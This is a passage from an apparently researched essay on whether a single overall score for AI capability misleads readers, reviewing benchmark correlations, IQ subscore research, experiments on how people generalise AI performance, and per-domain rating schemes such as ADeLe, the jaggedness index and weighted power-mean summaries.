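But most of the models struggled with different parts of the tests than people did. The researchers ranked the test conditions by how well each model did and compared that ranking with the human one. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, matched people about as closely as people matched each other. For the other eight, the correlation was near zero or negative. In the box search, people's main difficulty was remembering where they had looked. The models had a full record of their earlier moves, yet some still scored close to zero when the boxes appeared as an image. The human comparison group for the box and card tests had only 11 people, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but a score near zero on a task that people do well is hard to explain by the small sample.

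In the three-model example, a single number would lose nothing if it came with a conversion table. Someone who knew that R's overall position implies 90 on Test 1 and 40 on Test 2, and that people average 50 on both, would have R's whole profile. Epoch AI publishes part of such a table, as curves that give the expected score on each benchmark for a model at any point on the index. The conversion is imperfect for real models. In Ho and colleagues' data, predicted scores explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

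The overall score is often enough to tell which of several models is better. Judging whether a model can do a job as well as a person also requires the conversion and a human baseline. Readers may use their experience of people to fill in what the score leaves out, and assume that a system far above the human average at one thing must be at least competent at another.

### IQ scores with uneven parts

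Psychologists have also argued over whether a single IQ score fairly summarizes a person's abilities. Many were trained to disregard the full-scale IQ when its parts, such as verbal comprehension and processing speed, differ widely, on the grounds that an average of very unequal scores is meaningless.

Researchers tested this advice by checking whether the full-scale score still predicts how children do at school. *Validity of the Full-Scale IQ When There Is Significant Variability Among WISC-III and WISC-IV Factor Scores* (Watkins, Glutting and Lei, 2007) compared children with even and uneven scores on two editions of a widely used IQ test. The full-scale score predicted achievement about equally well in both groups. *Significant Factor Score Variability and the Validity of the WISC-III Full Scale IQ in Predicting Later Academic Achievement* (Freberg, Vandiver and colleagues, 2008) followed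 children from one special education assessment to the next and found the same result.

Catherine Fiorello and colleagues argued in 2007 that the full-scale IQ score is a poor basis for understanding children with disabilities, because their separate scores carry information that the total doesn't. Mark Daniel replied in *Scatter and the Construct Validity of FSIQ* (2007) with a simulation in which the full-scale score measured general ability equally well however far apart the separate scores were. The two positions are partly compatible, because a total can predict average marks accurately and still be no help in deciding whether a child needs extra time to read.

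These results are a reason not to assume, in premise 3, that an AI system's overall score is a bad predictor just because its profile is uneven. In school achievement, a child's strengths can offset weaknesses, just as they do in the total score. An overall AI score should likewise be a decent guide to performance across a broad mixture of office tasks, even for an uneven system.

A single number may not be a fair summary when a job depends on one weak ability, or when the outcome is something the test never measured, such as daily skills in the autism studies. AI profiles may also be more extreme than those in the IQ studies. In Morris and colleagues' example, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results would be 45 points on the IQ scale, although the two human comparison groups differed.

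### Haberman's rule for separate scores

A score for one part of a test can mislead if it is mostly noise. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a subscore only if it estimates a person's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over many equivalent versions of that part of the test. The total score can also estimate it because people who do well overall tend to do well on each part.

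In symbols, let $s$ be the observed subscore, $x$ the total score and $\tau_s$ the true subscore. The subscore is worth reporting if

$$\rho^2(s, \tau_s) > \rho^2(x, \tau_s)$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation. The left side is the subscore's reliability, the share of the differences in observed subscores that reflects true differences and not luck. The right side equals the reliability of the total multiplied by the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total.

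For example, a school test might have a reliability of 0.92 overall and 0.70 for its short spelling section, with a correlation of 0.95 between true spelling ability and true overall ability. The right side is then $0.95^2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.83$, which is more than 0.70. A teacher could therefore judge a pupil's spelling better from the total than from the spelling score, because the total is based on many more questions. If the correlation were only 0.80, the right side would fall to 0.59 and the spelling score would be worth reporting.

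Many subscores on real tests fail this rule. In *How Often Do Subscores Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied it to data from a range of tests and concluded that, to pass, a subscore must be both quite reliable and quite distinct from the rest of the test. A weighted average of the subscore and the total passed more often. An AI tester with only two or three benchmarks in a domain could use the same kind of average to move an erratic domain score closer to what the model's overall level would predict.

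To apply the rule to AI, testers would first need to estimate each domain's reliability. This requires either repeated runs on equivalent sets of questions or results for individual questions, which Ho and colleagues found were unavailable for many benchmarks. Large benchmarks should be reliable. If a model gets about 70% of 1,000 questions right, and the questions are a random sample from the domain, luck in the choice of questions moves its score by about 1.4 points. With 30 questions, luck moves it by about 8.4 points.

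Testers would also have to decide which models to include, because reliability depends on how much their true scores vary. The following figures assume a standard deviation of 15 points for a mixed group of old and new models and 3 points for the current leaders.

| | Mixed group | Current leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 30 questions | 0.76 | 0.11 |

If a 30-question benchmark separates models well in a mixed group, the score differences among the leaders are still almost all noise. The correlation between the domain and the total would probably be lower among the leaders too, so both sides of Haberman's inequality change, and only the calculation can show which side is larger. An exam board can estimate these correlations from thousands of pupils, but this is harder for a buyer, who may be choosing among ten or twenty current models, many of them variants of one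 another.

In the closest existing test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a single general factor or three factors. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. These gains appeared with linear methods, which made the best predictions overall, but the single factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

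An improvement of 0.037 is just under 4% of the variance, so a profile seems to add a modest amount of information about how a model will rank on another benchmark. Zhu's test is also harder to pass than Haberman's rule in one respect. Several factors must predict an unseen score, whereas Haberman's rule compares the total with a direct measurement of the domain. Direct measurements of large domains would often pass Haberman's rule, because AI testers can use many more questions than a pupil could sit through.

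Haberman's rule also has a limitation that matters more for AI than for exams. It only addresses whether a separate score helps tell test takers apart. In the three-model example, the total predicts Test 2 perfectly, so the rule would never favour a separate score for it. But a reader who saw only the total would not learn that all three models are worse than the average person at Test 2. To compare a system with people, a tester should publish the domain score and a human baseline even when the score fails the rule.

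## Whether people who read an overall score draw wrong conclusions

Premise 3 is that an overall score gives readers false beliefs. Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether this is true, because they are data about models, not readers.

### A test for "misleading"

Suppose researchers divide people at random into four groups. The first group learns nothing about a model's results, the second sees its overall score, the third sees its separate results, and the fourth sees both. Everyone then predicts how well the model will do particular jobs and decides whether to use it for each one.

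The overall score is misleading in a strong sense if people who see only that score do worse than people who see no score. It is misleading in a weak sense if they do worse than people who see only the separate results. The weak result is almost guaranteed when the separate results include the job in question, but it would still be a reason to publish them. Removing the overall tier helps only if people who see it alongside the separate results do worse than people who see the separate results alone.

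The answer would depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. For example, two hypothetical models might both score 80 overall, but one scores 40 on coding and the other 78. Someone who hasn't seen any scores might guess 60 for each model's coding score and be wrong by 20 and 18 points, while someone who relies on the overall score would guess 80 and be wrong by 40 and 2. If half the models in the experiment resemble the first and the rest resemble the second, relying on the overall score makes guesses slightly worse, with an average error of 21 points instead of 19. If only one in ten resembles the first, it makes guesses much better, with an average error of 5.8 points instead of 18.2. Researchers could therefore make almost any overall score look misleading by picking unusually uneven models.

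No published experiment appears to have compared what readers conclude from an overall AI tier with what they conclude from per-domain ratings. The closest studies recorded what people concluded after watching an AI system succeed or fail, so they provide only indirect evidence about published scores.

### Expecting one ability from another

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. On average, the third of participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI system to score 3.0 points higher than they did, and another person to score 0.8 points higher.

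The rest saw the true scores after every set. They noticed that the AI system was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities to be more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. When a low-scoring AI system did worse than they expected in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, which they had already underestimated. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

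The study's design caused part of the error. To match the scores of real people, the researchers chose language models separately for each topic, so the "AI system" combined different models and had a profile of scores that perhaps no single model had. Across real models, benchmark scores correlate more strongly than people's scores on mental tests do. The participants' assumption was sensible in general but wrong for the system they were judging.

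In a more recent experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day trip and 90% for answering questions about images. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next one right.

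For every 10 points higher that participants rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate on the next was about 3 points higher. So a person who finished the image questions believing the assistant was 85% accurate would start the grammar task with an estimate about 15 points higher than someone who had finished at 35%. With experience, participants revised their estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, would imply. The higher their estimate, the more often they let the assistant answer.

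Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict for real systems because success at one task is usually some evidence of ability at another. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that people would trust a model with untested tasks because of a high overall score. The researchers suggest showing users how reliable a system is in each domain, but they didn't test whether this would help.

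Some evidence also suggests that people expect AI systems to behave like humans. In the laboratory experiment *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment concerned choices, so it is only indirect evidence that people expect AI systems to have a human pattern of abilities.

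### From a wrong expectation to a wrong decision

A more capable model can cause more errors if its successes lead people to trust it too widely. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all mathematics, including single-variable calculus.

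Suppose the user has 100 problems of each of the three types. The first model is given only the arithmetic and gets it all right, while the second is given all 300 problems and gets 100 wrong. The second model also solves twice as many problems as the first, so whether the user made a bad decision depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks to see how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so they don't generalise from everything they see.

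The researchers then trained a small language model, BERT, to imitate these judgements, and checked how well the imitated beliefs fitted the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted best, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 fitted worst, at 0.379. But the best model scored only 0.392, so the finding that people have more false confidence in stronger models is based on very small differences. It also comes from simulated beliefs about models now several generations old.

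Better evidence of real harm comes from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first released in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants who used GPT-4 to invent and market a product worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

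The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the crucial clue was in the interview notes rather than the spreadsheet. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants tended to trust the model's analysis, which got the numbers right but missed the clue.

The experiment shows how much a mistaken belief about one domain can hurt professionals' work, even on familiar tasks. It doesn't show that an overall score produces such beliefs, because the consultants were judging fluent answers, not a ranking. It also didn't test anything like a per-domain rating, since no group was warned that GPT-4 was weak at combining spreadsheets with interviews. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its successors may well solve the case.

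People still follow wrong answers from models newer than the ones in that experiment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two candidate answers to each question. On a subset of low-confidence questions, they adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. They could somewhat tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but not well enough to gain anything on the questions the model got wrong.

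*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. In the study, 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

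The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such failures are surprising. Mean bids were 23 cents when the tool failed on easy diagrams and 25 cents when it failed on hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses if they can see it clearly, as they do with calculators. That would favour publishing profiles, because these participants had seen the tool succeed and fail on each kind of diagram.

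Participants also saw the tool's overall error rate before bidding, so of the group, this experiment comes closest to testing how people use a summary score. They seem to have responded weakly. As the error rate rose from 10% to 50%, the expected reward from a well-written prompt fell from 45 cents to 25, but the mean bid fell only from 27 cents to 21. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain why the bids started so low. Either way, they didn't put too much faith in a low overall error rate.

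### When the benchmark's tasks are not the reader's

An overall score can lead to a bad decision even if the reader knows exactly what it measures. The economist Joshua Gans sets out how in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026). A benchmark weights tasks in one way, and each organisation has its own mix of work. If $b_k$ is the benchmark's weight on task $k$, $w_k$ is that task's share of the organisation's work, and $\ell_k$ is the system's error rate on it, then

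$$\text{errors in use} - \text{errors on the benchmark} = \sum_k (w_k - b_k)\,\ell_k$$

The difference is positive when the organisation gives extra weight to tasks the system does badly, and negative when it gives extra weight to tasks the system does well.

For example, suppose System X makes errors on 4% of letters, 10% of bookkeeping tasks and 40% of handwritten forms, while System Y makes errors on 20% of each. The benchmark weights the three tasks equally.

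| | Letters | Bookkeeping | Handwritten forms | X's errors | Y's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | one third | one third | one third | 18% | 20% |
| Clinic | 10% | 20% | 70% | 30.4% | 20% |
| Publisher | 70% | 20% | 10% | 8.8% | 20% |

A clinic that buys X because it ranks first on the benchmark will have about 10 more errors in every 100 tasks than it would with Y. The publisher is right to buy X, but the benchmark understates how much better X is for the publisher's work. Gans concludes that AI companies should report results by category of task so that buyers can apply their own weights. Buyers can do this only if they know their own task mix, and Gans's model also covers when it is worth auditing that mix before committing to a system.

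An earlier version, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), explains how an average can also put people off a useful system. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

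A hospital that knows only an AI system's overall reliability might be right to reject it, even if the system could safely do some of the hospital's tasks. If the hospital also knew how reliable the system was on each task, it could use the system for the ones it does well.

Gans's papers are theoretical, so the size of the problem depends on how uneven real systems are. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of openly available models with similar overall accuracy in English. The median pair differed by 1.24 percentage points overall and by 4.70 points in a typical subject. Even the most different pair differed by an average of 8.46 points across subjects, and some of that is probably noise. A buyer who treated such models as interchangeable would usually make a modest error, much smaller than the clinic's. Gaps could be larger in specialised work that the tests don't cover.

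Overall rankings look worse when compared with individual users' preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models by each user's own choices between pairs of answers, and found that most users' rankings had almost nothing in common with the overall one. It concludes that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection". That goes further than the evidence, because each user's ranking is based on far fewer comparisons than the overall ranking, so chance could account for some of the mismatch. The result also doesn't show that users would follow the leaderboard against their own experience.

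### Who sees only the score

Expert evaluators can disagree about a system's overall capability, even though they should be the hardest readers to mislead, because they see the separate results and often produced them. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge AI by its best results see rapid progress, while people who judge it by its worst see slow progress, since every model so far still makes basic mistakes. Coey adds that waiting for the worst results to reach human level is less cautious than it sounds, because an uneven system's other abilities will be far above that level by then. The essay offers no data, but profiles do seem to have a limit here. Readers who see every result still have to combine them, and they may do it less consistently than a published formula would.

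Buyers vary more in how much they rely on an overall score. A large company can try several models on its own work before paying for one, so a bad score in a table would matter little. A small firm may have only a ranking and a price list. If its work is a broad mixture, a single score might lead it to a better choice than a dozen separate ones would. In the same way, one nutrition grade suits a shopper who wants the healthiest breakfast cereal, but a shopper with high blood pressure needs to know the salt content. A fair experiment would include both general choices and choices that depend on a specific need, since testing only one kind would decide the result in advance.

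Officials and journalists probably depend more on overall scores than buyers do, because they seldom use a system for the tasks they write rules or articles about. Someone who reads in the news that a model "came first" may never see its separate results. This is a guess, because the experiments described here did not test how officials or journalists interpret a ranking. Most recruited online participants, and one recruited consultants. A company that publishes a leaderboard could begin to investigate by showing some visitors the overall rank and others the separate results, then asking both groups to choose a model for a specific job.

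## How to rate an AI system domain by domain

A tester publishing a capability profile has to decide which domains to rate, what scale to use, which people to compare the system with, how to turn test results into ratings, and how to show uncertainty. These decisions can change how strong the same system looks and how much its abilities seem to vary across domains.

### From tests to a profile

Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose the domains. The first uses mental abilities from psychology, such as memory and reasoning. There are usually only ten to twenty of these, but an employer can't easily tell what a weakness in working memory means for payroll work. The second uses practical skills such as coding or writing. These are easier to interpret, but there are so many (one European catalogue has about 14,000) that any short list is somewhat arbitrary. The third uses the tasks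 that people currently give to AI systems. This suits officials who study AI's effects on jobs, but the list goes out of date as people change how they use the systems.

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are, so testers who want to compare domains have to base the scale on something else, such as written descriptions of each level, the scores of a human group, or the difficulty of the tasks.

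When evaluators compare a system with a group of people, the rating depends on who is in the group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. If the system could search the internet and the people could not, a test of historical knowledge would compare its searching with their memory. For some purposes, experts are a better comparison. A bank that wants to know whether a system threatens its security should compare it with skilled programmers.

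Burnell and colleagues recommend scoring each domain with several kinds of task in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower the result. The questions should be private, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training, and an outside body should check the questions and the results. Testers can then average the results within each domain or fit a statistical model to them.

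Running the same test several times shows how much a system's answers vary by chance. It doesn't show whether the tasks were well chosen or whether a "reasoning" test measures reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues count both as sources of uncertainty. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that an ability may not last from one session to the next. A system might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow. Reynolds suggests retesting under different conditions and calculating the correlation between the old and new profiles. But the correlation only compares the pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and would still be 1 if every score fell by half, so testers should also report how much the scores changed.

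### Nine abilities, ten domains or ten faculties

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI in nine areas, including language, creativity, vision and the handling of objects. Each area has five levels, with a short description of what systems at each level can do accurately and consistently. The top level represents full human equivalence. The indicators describe the state of AI in general, not one product. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, worked on them with more than 50 experts over five years and published them in a trial version.

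In that version, current AI was between level 2 and level 3 in every area. Those ratings are out of date, but they show how a coarse scale can make very uneven abilities look almost equal. Such a scale may be enough for a ministry planning what schools should teach, but a buyer choosing between two systems needs a finer one.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rates individual models on ten domains taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

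| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but the table shows what the total leaves out. GPT-5 gained 30 points overall but none in storing long-term memories. Someone who took its total of 57 to mean "a bit more than half as capable as an educated adult" would wrongly expect it to remember some of what a user told it last week.

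Reynolds objects to the equal weights, which make speed count as much as memory storage. A slow system can still learn, but one that can't store anything can't build on experience. Reynolds proposes basing the weights partly on how closely each ability relates to general intelligence in people, and gives an example with 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

Those weights raise GPT-5's total in the table from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30. So they make a system with no long-term storage look better, which is the opposite of the objection's purpose. The example gives storage less weight than before, but giving it somewhat more wouldn't have solved the problem either, because other abilities can always make up for a zero in an average. Reynolds's more useful suggestion is to publish the totals from both sets of weights so that readers can see how much the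 choice matters.

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not adding the ratings up. They list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. A system's profile gives, for each faculty, the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. They argue that a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, however well it does on the rest. This amounts to a lowest-score rule, and GPT-5's zero would count heavily under it. The profiles in their paper are of imaginary systems, though, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

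### How ADeLe predicts results on new tasks

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") rates both AI systems and tasks on the same scales, so a tester can estimate how a system will do on a task it has never tried. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

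Eleven of the 18 scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that makes no such demand, to 5 and above, and every level has a written description and three sample questions. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires understanding that she still believes the marble is in the basket, so the puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

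Zhou and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4o, apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels five human raters agreed on. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks don't match their labels. For example, a civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on many other abilities, so a tester who used it for the "logic" row of a profile would partly be measuring those abilities.

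To rate a system on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve like the one behind Epoch AI's index. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. At each level, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. Otherwise, a system might fail a level-3 chemistry question because the question also requires level-5 logic.

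Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, had an ability rating of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers had included many more copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability rating would still have been 4.3. The rating also doesn't depend on which other models the testers include, whereas the general factor in studies of many models does.

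Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. The program used the question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these programs with a language model they had trained to make the same predictions from the question's text. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the tested model got right receives a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

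| Questions to predict | Program using demand levels | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand levels helped most where the questions were least familiar, and the program took four seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours for the language model. Predictions were less reliable for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, where the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough to defeat it. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the method needs harder questions before it can say much about them. (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The nearest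 figure in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is for familiar tasks and isn't an accuracy.)

These results are good evidence for rating tasks by what they demand, but weaker evidence that a system needs 18 ratings instead of one. Predicting from a system's average score gets exactly 0.5 on this test, because the prediction is the same for every question. A fairer comparison would combine one overall ability for the system with one overall difficulty for each question, much as Epoch AI's index does for whole benchmarks. None of the paper's main comparisons does this. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set.

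### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a way to summarise the unevenness itself. They start from the $z$ values described earlier, which give a system's distance from the human average on each task. The jaggedness index, $J$, is the standard deviation of these values across $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the $z$ values. An index of 0 means that the system is equally far above or below people on every task. Their example compares two Google models on the mathematics competition and visual puzzles described earlier:

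| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average $\bar z$ | Index $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between their scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks, but much more on the visual puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak, so Gemini 3 Pro has a lower $J$. Google has since released newer models.

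The index is also a single number, and it loses as much information as other single numbers do. A system can have an index of 0 whether it is far worse or far better than people at everything. Publishing the average alongside the index would distinguish these cases, but the main problem would remain, because readers still couldn't tell which domains a system is good or bad at. From Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 0.49 and index of 1.50, a reader could work out that its two results were about 2 and −1, but not which one was for mathematics. With ten domains, the reader couldn't even work out the results.

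The choice of tests also affects the index. The mathematics competition has 15 questions, so full marks give a $z$ of 2.50. Full marks on the visual puzzles give only 1.57, because people do better on them. A system that got everything right on both tests would have an index of 0.47, even though it had shown no weakness on either.

The index could still be useful for tracking a trend on a fixed set of tests. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may work alongside people who cover their weak spots, while more even systems may eventually replace those people. Researchers would need some measure of unevenness to test that idea, but an employer deciding which jobs to hand over to a system would need its domain-by-domain profile.

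### Uneven domains and human categories

Per-domain ratings are open to the same objection as an overall tier, because a domain can be uneven inside. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates as 79% for monitoring the training of new models and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Success also depended on how long a person would need for the task:

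| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A single rating for "AI research", or even for "coding", would average over a gap of 54 points between two kinds of task. Some of that gap may exist because one kind is harder. Difficulty matters just as much in other domains. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

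Testers could split the domains further, but performance would still be uneven within each part. They can reasonably stop when another split would no longer change anyone's decision. An OpenAI manager assigning work needs separate figures for monitoring and for writing code, but a shop that wants help with its website needs neither. Testers can also add a column naming the weakest kind of task in each domain, to warn readers that the rating is an average.

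Another objection is that categories drawn from human psychology may not suit AI. Burnell and colleagues accept that some abilities have no close human counterpart. For example, a language model takes in text directly, without seeing or touching it, and some systems measure distance with lasers. A test designed for people may also measure something different in a model. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can pass a test of understanding other minds by matching it to similar tests in its training data. The model might then fail in an unfamiliar situation.

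Memory is particularly hard to rate. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage means something different to a user whose software saves and searches past conversations. Reynolds suspects that such aids conceal a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools, because separating them from the model is increasingly impractical. Their approach seems right for a buyer, as long as the report lists the tools.

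However, a category is worth including if it helps people predict what a system can do, even if it doesn't match how the system works internally. Testers can check whether those predictions are right. Prunty and colleagues also asked employees which abilities their jobs require. They used tests to judge the AI systems instead of asking employees to do so, because employees know their own work better than they know AI.

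### Noise, selection and readers

Rating more domains creates more chances for error. Suppose two systems are equally good in every domain, and any single comparison, including an overall one, has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a clear difference. With ten independent domains, the chance of at least one false difference is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and with 18 it is about 60%. A buyer who searches a long profile for a domain where two systems differ will therefore often find a difference that is due to chance.

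Prunty and colleagues started with 18 abilities and had two AI models rate how much of each ability about 19,500 test questions required. The models' ratings hardly agreed on two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those two. Many of the remaining 16 tended to occur in the same questions, which made them hard to measure separately, so the researchers merged them into eight. A short profile of abilities that testers can measure well is better than a long, noisy one. Haberman's rule for exam subscores would lead testers to drop or merge ratings for much the same reason.

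A company can also exploit a long profile by advertising only its product's best ratings. It has less choice with one official score, although it can still choose among rival indices. Testers can make selective reporting harder by fixing the list of domains before they see any results, using the same list for every system, and leaving a visible blank where a company hasn't supplied a result. The private questions and outside checks that Burnell and colleagues recommend would also help. A company could still advertise its best rating, but anyone could look up the others.

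Readers may average even an accurate profile in their heads or remember only one row, much as the two severity ratings for autism became a single level. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles might confuse users. They recommend better public education about AI and careful design, and say researchers urgently need to find out what works.

The headline of one news article on OpenAI's figures, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), encouragingly kept the contrast between strong and weak tasks. But the article's summary line stated that agents complete "46% of multi-hour research jobs", although that figure covers only tasks of two to four hours. For longer tasks it was 35%.

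Computer programs will also read some profiles, and they can process long tables easily. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI agents could use published profiles to decide which model to call for each part of a job. A model could also warn a user that it performs poorly on a task and recommend another model. Neither use requires a summary, but people who read reports, write rules or approve purchases will probably keep making summaries, whether or not testers supply them.

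### A profile with a stated summary rule

Testers can at least make sure that the summary follows a rule anyone can check. Prunty and colleagues provide a formula for this. They asked 410 employees in six areas of work to choose their most important activities and divide 100 points among the abilities that each one needs. For a given activity, the points become weights $w_k$, and the system's suitability is a weighted power mean of its abilities $\theta_k$:

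$$S = \left(\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At $p = 1$ the formula is an ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest one matters. At $p = 0$, where the formula as written doesn't work, its limit is the geometric mean, and Prunty and colleagues use that. The invented Systems A and B from earlier, which had the same average, show the effect. The weights here are equal:

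| Rule | System A (5, 4, 4, 3, 1) | System B (3, 3, 4, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, $p = 1$ | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Geometric mean, $p = 0$ | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| $p = -1$ | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Lowest rating, $p \to -\infty$ | 1 | 3 |

Someone who disagrees with the tester's rule can put in a different $p$ and recalculate.

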